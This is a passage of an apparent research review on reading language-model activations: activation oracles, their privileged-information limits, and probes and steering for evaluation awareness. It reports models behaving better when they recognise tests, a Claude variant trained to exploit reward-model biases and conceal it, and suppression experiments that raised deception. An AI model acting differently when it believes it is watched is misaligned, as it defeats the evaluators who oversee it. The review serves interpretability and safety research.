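Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The prompt continues with an ordinary question, for instance about the model's secret word.

The oracles had never received activations from a secret-keeping model, but they named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. The scores on the encoded instructions were 59% and 52%. The Taboo result is better evidence because the word was nowhere in the prompt, whereas an oracle could in principle recover an encoded instruction from the activations and decode it itself.

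### The privileged-information objection

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, argued that many apparent successes of verbalisers could arise without privileged information, meaning information about the model that we could not get by prompting it. A verbaliser might only reconstruct the input from the activations and then answer from its own general knowledge. For example, given a vector produced by the words "United States", it can name the currency without finding out anything about the model being studied.

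Li and colleagues first compared verbalisers with the same language model given only the text and the question. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of factual question used in earlier work.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and had a language model answer from the reconstruction. When the reconstruction used the activations for the whole input, this method did about as well as the LatentQA verbaliser on most of the questions. This fits Nikolaou and colleagues' finding that a prompt can be recovered exactly from a model's activations. Success on these questions therefore cannot rule out that verbalisers work by reconstructing the input, though the result does not prove that they do.

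A better test needs facts that the model under study has learned and the verbaliser has not. Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and with invented names and attributes it was zero for every attribute. In the shuffled version, the verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the ones the model had learned, so it was mostly inferring the attributes from the names.

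In the reverse experiment, the verbaliser knew the invented people and the other model did not. A faithful description should have contained no facts about them, but the LatentQA verbaliser gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a random guess would be right at least a tenth of the time. The higher figures suggest that the verbaliser answered from its own knowledge.

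Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. They gave the model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked an oracle about the person's attributes. The oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35%. Each value often belonged to only three to five of the hundred people, so guesses would be right much less often. Neither the input nor the oracle's training contained the facts, so some of the information must have come from the activations. This is evidence against the claim that verbalisers never convey privileged information, but it gives little reason to trust a particular answer, since most were wrong.

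### Same words, different internal states

One control for text reconstruction keeps the words the same and changes what came before them. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-32B maths problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact. For example, one problem gave the length and width of a swimming pool, and its counterpart gave only the area. They took 54 neutral fragments from the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", that could appear in either case. Given the activations for a fragment, an oracle reached the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

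This is strong evidence against relying on that oracle for the task, but much weaker evidence about Qwen, whose activations almost certainly differed between the two versions. The oracle may have been unable to read the difference, and a probe trained on the same fragments could help test this.

The same group also asked oracles about topics that Qwen models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation identified the withheld information about as well as the oracles did. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it already contained the censored facts, and its extra training seems to have weakened the censorship.

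In another experiment, the oracle did detect a change that wasn't evident from the text. The researchers steered Qwen towards talking like a pirate, but so weakly that a language model reading the output did not detect the steering.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage text reconstruction during training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked about the second. They instructed a language model to write questions that were hard to answer from the words of the first part alone. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still made things up frequently, and further training on narrow tasks did not make them better than linear probes.

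Asking the oracle repeatedly helps to some extent. On the Taboo task, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases but raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the oracle had relevant knowledge or biases of its own, because it might then repeat the same guess.

### Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

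Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, have since trained verbalisers without questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, pair a verbaliser V, which turns an activation vector h into a text, with a reconstructor R, which turns the text back into a vector. Training reduces the average of

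‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Nobody asks the verbaliser a question, so a question's wording cannot suggest an answer. The verbaliser still copied parts of the input, but its texts were too short to reproduce the longer inputs in full.

This objective rewards any detail that helps to reconstruct the vector, even if no later layer uses it. The descriptions also contain false details. Given a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the text did not mention. General themes were more reliable than specific details, as were claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers could check claims about the input against the text, but they had no similar record for checking claims about what the model was planning or thought.

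Researchers can use the reconstructor to test a description by intervention. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with related words, and converted both versions back into vectors. They then added the difference to the model's activations. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time.

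That edit might simply have made mouse-related words more likely, but another experiment is harder to explain this way. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the resulting vector increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. This suggests that the description had captured something about the reward that can influence the choice of number. Like other steering experiments, it does not establish how much that information contributes without steering.

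The team also tested whether AI agents could discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in the systems that score a model's answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents with a verbaliser could identify the cause without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of that same model, so it may have drawn on knowledge in its own weights. An auditor might not mind, because the knowledge came from the suspect model either way, but Li and colleagues' objection still applies if the result is used as evidence about what the activations carried. A verbaliser may also fail to report knowledge it has. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe …*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that oracles built from models with a hidden quirk rarely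 identified the quirk.

### When hidden information counts as belief

Even if a description is correct, the model may not know or believe its content. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for a representation to count as a belief. Roughly, it should usually be right where the model is well placed to be right (accuracy), the claims it marks as true should fit together (coherence), it should work the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should use it (use). Coherence and uniformity come in degrees. Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone, because many different internal structures could have either. Uniformity would also let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where they cannot check the answers.

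The probes for hidden factual knowledge meet these conditions only in part. They rank answers fairly accurately, but the poor transfer that Orgad and colleagues found counts against uniformity. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately did not measure coherence, though they acknowledge that a model may not fully know France's capital unless it also knows related facts, such as which country Paris is in. Neither group tested whether the model uses the information that the probes recover.

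The evidence of use is much stronger for the model with the secret about gender, because the secret affects its advice on many topics. Herrmann and Levinstein note that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. On such an account, one could argue from the model's advice, which suits a woman, that it believes the user is female, even if no tool can find that belief in its activations. The model's denials are a difficulty for this argument, but people also deny things they believe.

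The other two secrets are not obviously beliefs. The word "gold" is neither true nor false, and an encoded instruction to reply in Polish is closer to an aim. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should recover such differences by explaining AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside, wanting it to be hot, or thinking it 70% likely. A central challenge, which he calls "thought logging", is to build systems that record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time. He examines probes, sparse autoencoders and written chains of reasoning as possible methods, along with philosophical theories of how mental states get their content.

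Most of the methods in this section recover a content but not the model's attitude toward it. A word list containing "female" could come from a model that takes its user to be a woman, or from one continuing a story about a woman. Only the first state should change the model's advice to the user. A thought log would have to record that difference. It would also have to list attitudes one by one, which Ramsey and colleagues doubted was possible for a network that stores everything in the same weights.

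## Awareness of being tested: tests by steering

A thought log would also need to record whether a model takes its situation to be a test. Developers judge a new model partly by its behaviour in staged situations, such as an email inbox containing material for blackmail. If the model behaves better because it recognises the staging, the results are a poor guide to how it will treat real users. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being evaluated.

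Developers usually look for awareness of being tested in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, and Opus 4.5 did so in 11.0%.

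Earlier studies that edited remarks about testing in models' written reasoning reached different conclusions about whether awareness of being tested changes models' behavior. According to Donnelly and colleagues, one found that the edits changed how often models acted covertly, and another found at most small effects on models' answers.

### A direction from sixteen pairs of prompts

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of short prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair suggests ordinary use ("You are talking to a real user:") and the other suggests a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator:"). At each layer, they took the activations at the last token and subtracted the average for the test prompts from the average for the ordinary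 ones. A new prompt's score is its position along the resulting direction, and a low score means it looks like a test.

The researchers scored 100 messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen MASK prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen WildChat message, exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model. For random directions, it stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

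Random directions are a weak control, because MASK prompts and chat messages also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues argue that the direction is unlikely to reflect such differences, since the paired prompts differ only in whether they suggest a test. The results for Nemotron, the largest model, give reason to doubt this. Its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. When scores were averaged over all of a prompt's tokens, chat messages tended to score higher than MASK prompts in the middle layers, the reverse of the expected order, with an AUROC of about 0.3. A cut-off set on two other benchmarks also failed on MASK because the order had reversed, which should not happen if the direction is a general sign of being tested.

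Next, each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored the text for awareness of being tested. A score of 0 meant none, 1 a weak or ambiguous hint, 2 an explicit statement, and 3 that the model said it was adapting its answer to the test. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs scored 0, and most of the others scored 1. (A looser judge found far more awareness in the Olmo models, but it was mostly counting remarks about the role the prompt had assigned.)

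The probe's scores hardly predicted which outputs these would be. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between the two scores was below 0.19 in absolute value. The probe's highest correlation was below the highest for random directions in four of the six models, and slightly above it in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 against 0.124).

The figure of 0.19 needs some care, because stated awareness was so rare. If a share p of the outputs has a score above zero, and nearly all of those scores are equal, even a perfect probe can reach a rank correlation of only about

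√(3p(1 − p))

The table gives this ceiling for each model, along with the results of the steering experiment described below.

| Model | Outputs scoring above 0 (%) | Highest possible correlation | Largest rise in average score from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 0.39 | about 1.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3 | 0.39 | irregular |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2 | 0.31 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1 | 0.41 | about 0.2 |
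| Gemma4-31B | 1.3 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Nemotron-49B | 0.2 | 0.07 | not tested |

A correlation of 0.188 in Qwen3-32B is therefore almost half the maximum, and Nemotron could not have reached 0.1 whatever its activations contained. The comparison with random directions avoids this problem but still gives the probe little support. The test was also harder than the first one because all 1,000 prompts came from the same benchmark. The probe had to predict which tests the model would remark on, but it had only been shown to distinguish tests from conversations.

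### Pushing along the direction

Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models as the models answered MASK prompts. They rescaled the direction to the average length of the activations and added it at one layer at a time, at various strengths. Steering towards the test end raised the average awareness score by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. In Qwen3-32B the effect varied irregularly between layers, and some settings produced empty replies. Steering the other way did not consistently lower the scores, but the averages started between 0.03 and 0.07, so they could hardly fall.

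So steering along the direction can make a model talk about being tested, although a prompt's natural position along it only weakly predicts whether the model will do so. Heidari and colleagues correctly conclude that the direction can causally influence what models say about evaluation, but this does not show that models normally mention tests because of their position along it. The strongest pushes were roughly as long as the activations themselves, and such unnatural activations can activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not. A simpler explanation may be that a strong push just makes evaluation a likely topic, since the direction comes from prompts that mention an evaluator. The researchers did not steer with other directions for comparison. A random one would probably not make a model talk about tests, but one for suspicion or school exams might.

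The low correlations also don't show that the direction has little to do with the models' behavior. MASK was designed to measure lying, but Heidari and colleagues used only its prompts and did not check whether the answers were honest. A model could lie less often on the prompts that look most like tests without ever mentioning a test.

The Olmo models are available at several stages of training, so the researchers could track how the direction changed. It already separated tests from conversations in the base models, and did so better after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It barely changed after that. The directions from the three later stages had cosine similarities of at least 0.998 with one another, compared with 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) with those from the base models.

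The effect of steering did change. It grew with each stage in the 7B model. In the 32B model, it was strongest in the base version, weaker after the next two stages and stronger again in the final reasoning version. The claim in the paper's abstract that steering effects grow at every stage therefore fits only the 7B model. These results show that later layers can come to respond differently to a direction that has hardly changed, and a probe would not reveal this.

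### A direction that steers but does not predict

Heidari and colleagues had no independent record of which prompts a model had recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues created such a record by training a "model organism", a model with a deliberately planted trait. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put § in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training removed most remarks about tests from the model's reasoning but kept the § in its answers.

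How often the sign appears depends strongly on what the model is told. On one set of harmful requests, a system prompt announcing an evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94%. A system prompt saying there was no evaluation kept the share below 1% on every set tested. The sign is an imperfect label, however, because it rarely appeared on tasks that required tools, even when the prompt announced an evaluation.

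Donnelly and colleagues computed a direction from Hua's 16 pairs on the original Qwen model. They used it to steer the trained model and, separately, to predict the sign from activations recorded just before the model began reasoning.

| Prompts | Answers with the sign (%) | Steered towards test (%) | Steered towards ordinary use (%) | AUROC for predicting the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 62.6 | 37.9 | 0.931 |
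| WildChat | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 0.477 |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 56.4 | 0.2 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 4.8 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 0.443 |

On the last three sets, steering worked well in both directions, although the predictions were no better than guessing. On BBH, the predictions were excellent, but steering towards "test" had no effect. The BBH predictions were so good because every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

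A network with two hidden units shows how a direction can control something it cannot predict. Suppose h1 is 1 if the model has recognised a test and 0 if not, while h2 depends on the topic and varies evenly between −10 and 10. The sign appears whenever h1 is above 0.5. Along the direction d = (0.6, 0.8), a prompt's score is

0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2

Variation due to topic is much larger than the difference between tests and other prompts, so the AUROC is only about 0.54. But adding d raises h1 by 0.6, which makes the sign appear for every prompt, and subtracting d makes it disappear for every prompt. In this network, recognition of a test controls the sign on ordinary inputs, and d steers because it partly overlaps with the unit that carries the recognition. Successful steering can therefore lead researchers to something the model uses even when the direction barely works as a detector. However,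 the steering result would look the same if d had worked through a normally dormant unit instead.

This explanation is plausible for the trained Qwen model, because the pushes were fairly gentle, at 10% to 12% of the activations' length in each of six layers. Other methods predicted the sign somewhat better. The Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words by replacing the later layers with their average linear effect, did best, with a median AUROC of 0.717 over the four sets. The best of ten linear probes reached 0.661, and an activation oracle reached 0.632. But all three were close to chance on Triggers, so none reliably detects unstated awareness.

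### Directions that predict but do not steer

A study of financial risk found the opposite mismatch. People who are losing money on a bet or investment that is still open tend to take more risk, hoping to get even. Once they have closed it and accepted the loss, they tend to take less. Economists call this the realization effect. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for the distinction between open and closed outcomes in the model Gemma 3 4B. They took the difference between average activations at layer 18 over 756 pairs of prompts. The resulting direction also separated open from closed outcomes in new prompts, including some written by another model.

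Walsh and Barkett then steered Gemma along this direction on 648 prompts about casinos and investments, each of which required the model to choose a wager of 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Pushing towards "closed" at four strengths raised the average wager by 7 to 15 francs, and pushing towards "open" raised it by 12. The median change was zero every time. If the direction controlled risk-taking, opposite pushes should have had opposite effects, so the small increases probably came from steering disturbing the model in a general way. Steering also sometimes made the model break the required answer format, and only about three-quarters of the prompts gave usable comparisons.

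The model's behaviour without steering supports the same conclusion. Across all the prompts, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a wager 84 francs larger. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for differences between the prompts, such as the subject and the sum of money, this fell to 5 francs, which could easily be chance. Within matched pairs, larger differences in score did not go with larger differences in behaviour (the correlations were 0.07 for wagers and 0.00 for risk).

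Gemma also did badly when asked directly whether an outcome was open or closed, answering correctly 52% of the time. Steering raised its share of "closed" answers only from 14% to 20%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it only to 12%. The model apparently made little use of the distinction even when answering this question, but the result is tentative because some of the prompts accidentally repeated the instructions.

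All this is fairly good evidence that Gemma's wagers do not depend on this direction at layer 18. It is weaker evidence on whether a representation can produce the realization effect, because the language models that Walsh and Barkett tested did not show the human pattern to begin with. Those models bet more after closed losses, whereas people bet less.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tried to use a predictor of correct answers to make a model answer correctly more often. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, a probe read the activations for the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. Part of this predictive power came from differences in question difficulty. But when Kirin compared a right and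 a wrong answer to the same question in a second set of puzzles, the probe still scored the right one higher 74% of the time.

Kirin chose steering directions in seven ways:

- the weights of a probe
- a rescaled version of those weights
- the difference between average activations for successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained modules, each with a different training goal

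None of them consistently improved the answers to new questions. One module had earned more reward during training, but on 12 new tasks it did no better than a random direction of the same size. Steering did change the model's output, so the failure was not due to a faulty procedure. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, whose needle can be moved without adding fuel.

The negative result is weaker than seven failures might suggest, because the evaluations were small and the directions came from older probes, not from the one that scored 0.758. A model can mention a test at almost any point, so crude steering may be enough to make it do so, but solving a logic puzzle takes a series of correct steps that no fixed vector can supply. Steering towards correct answers might therefore fail even if the model did use the signal, for instance to decide when to check its work.

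The signal may also be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. The probe picked the right answer in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came sooner, but in only 52% of the others. This suggests it mostly detected when the model was reaching a wrong answer quickly. A classifier given only the visible words of the same 48 tokens did about as well.

### Thirty-six versions of the same direction

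Both Heidari's and Donnelly's groups steered with a direction from one set of 16 prompt pairs. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the choice of prompts matters. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of describing ordinary use, and put identical tasks inside each. Pairing each evaluation wording with each ordinary-use wording gave 36 directions for every model. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. For different pairs of wordings, the similarity was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

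The choice of wording can reverse a conclusion. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models distinguish evaluations from ordinary use more clearly. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, Noël found a correlation of +0.94 between model size and probe score with one pair of wordings. Changing only the description of ordinary use changed the correlation to −0.82. Of the 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Adding more test questions would hardly help, because the models' ranking changed with the wording.

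Noël also found that directions with no information about evaluation could reproduce a substantial part of the published scores. The test items in those studies were mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions and the non-test items were real requests, so the two groups differed on the surface. Heidari's comparison of MASK with WildChat may have a similar weakness.

Models may still represent being tested, and Noël does not claim otherwise. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, which could reflect a shared signal. If a model's behaviour depends on recognising tests, steering with the shared part should change that behaviour about as much as steering with any complete direction, and steering with the parts specific to each wording should change it little. Noël did not steer the models, but this would be easy to check with the 36 directions. Until someone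 does, the differences between models in Heidari's steering results could also be partly due to how well one set of prompts suited each model.

### Suppressing awareness and measuring conduct

Anthropic has tested the effect on behavior more directly and reports the results in the system cards it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments that inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness, both in scenarios staged to tempt it into misbehaving and in longer conversations with an automated auditor. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model mentioned being tested much less often with these representations inhibited, and in some cases misbehaved more.

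In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes three vectors derived from pairs of prompts. The first contrasts an agent that recognises a test with one that does not, the second contrasts monitored with unmonitored output, and the third contrasts agents that do and do not behave differently when observed. Researchers subtracted each vector from the activations of an early version of the model, scaled to a tenth of the activations' typical length. This was about the largest size they could use before the model's output became strange. For comparison, they also subtracted vectors derived from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

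Suppressing the three awareness vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The model's willingness to help users with harmful requests increased most. It also obeyed harmful system prompts and deceived users slightly more, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The irrelevant vectors had little or no effect. Even with the awareness vectors suppressed, the model misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

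Results for later models vary. Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models, according to a system card passage quoted in *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal representations largely distinguished evaluations from real use. Anthropic described the effects on its behaviour so far as "only modest".

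These experiments come closer than Heidari's to the question that matters for safety, because they measure what the model does, use much weaker steering and compare the results with those from irrelevant vectors. They support the view that something in these directions restrains the models during tests, but it is less certain that this is awareness of being tested. Prompts about tests and monitoring may also differ from their counterparts in how suspicious or risky the situation seems, and a less suspicious model would also be more willing to help a real user with a harmful request. That would fit the finding that cooperation with misuse increased the most. The irrelevant vectors cannot rule this out, because topics like trains are unrelated to suspicion.

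Running the same suppression on conversations that the model does not take for tests would help show how the vectors work. They should have little effect there if they work by removing awareness of a test, but if they make the model less wary in general, it should become more compliant there too. Anthropic already has suitable material from real coding sessions, where its tools found signs of unstated awareness in only 7 of about 2,700 turns.

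Suppression also subtracts the same amount from every activation, whether or not the model has recognised a test, so it may push activations outside the range seen in ordinary use. Che and Li's method of exchanging natural values would avoid this. Researchers could run a staged scenario twice, once with a detail that reveals the staging and once without it, and copy only the value along the awareness direction from one run into the other.

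Anthropic made one comparison without steering. Mythos Preview had especially high rates of unstated awareness of being tested in certain kinds of scenario, such as those where it faces being shut down. It did not behave obviously better or worse in these scenarios than in others. But they also differ from the others in how strongly they tempt a model to misbehave, so stronger temptation could hide a restraining effect of awareness.
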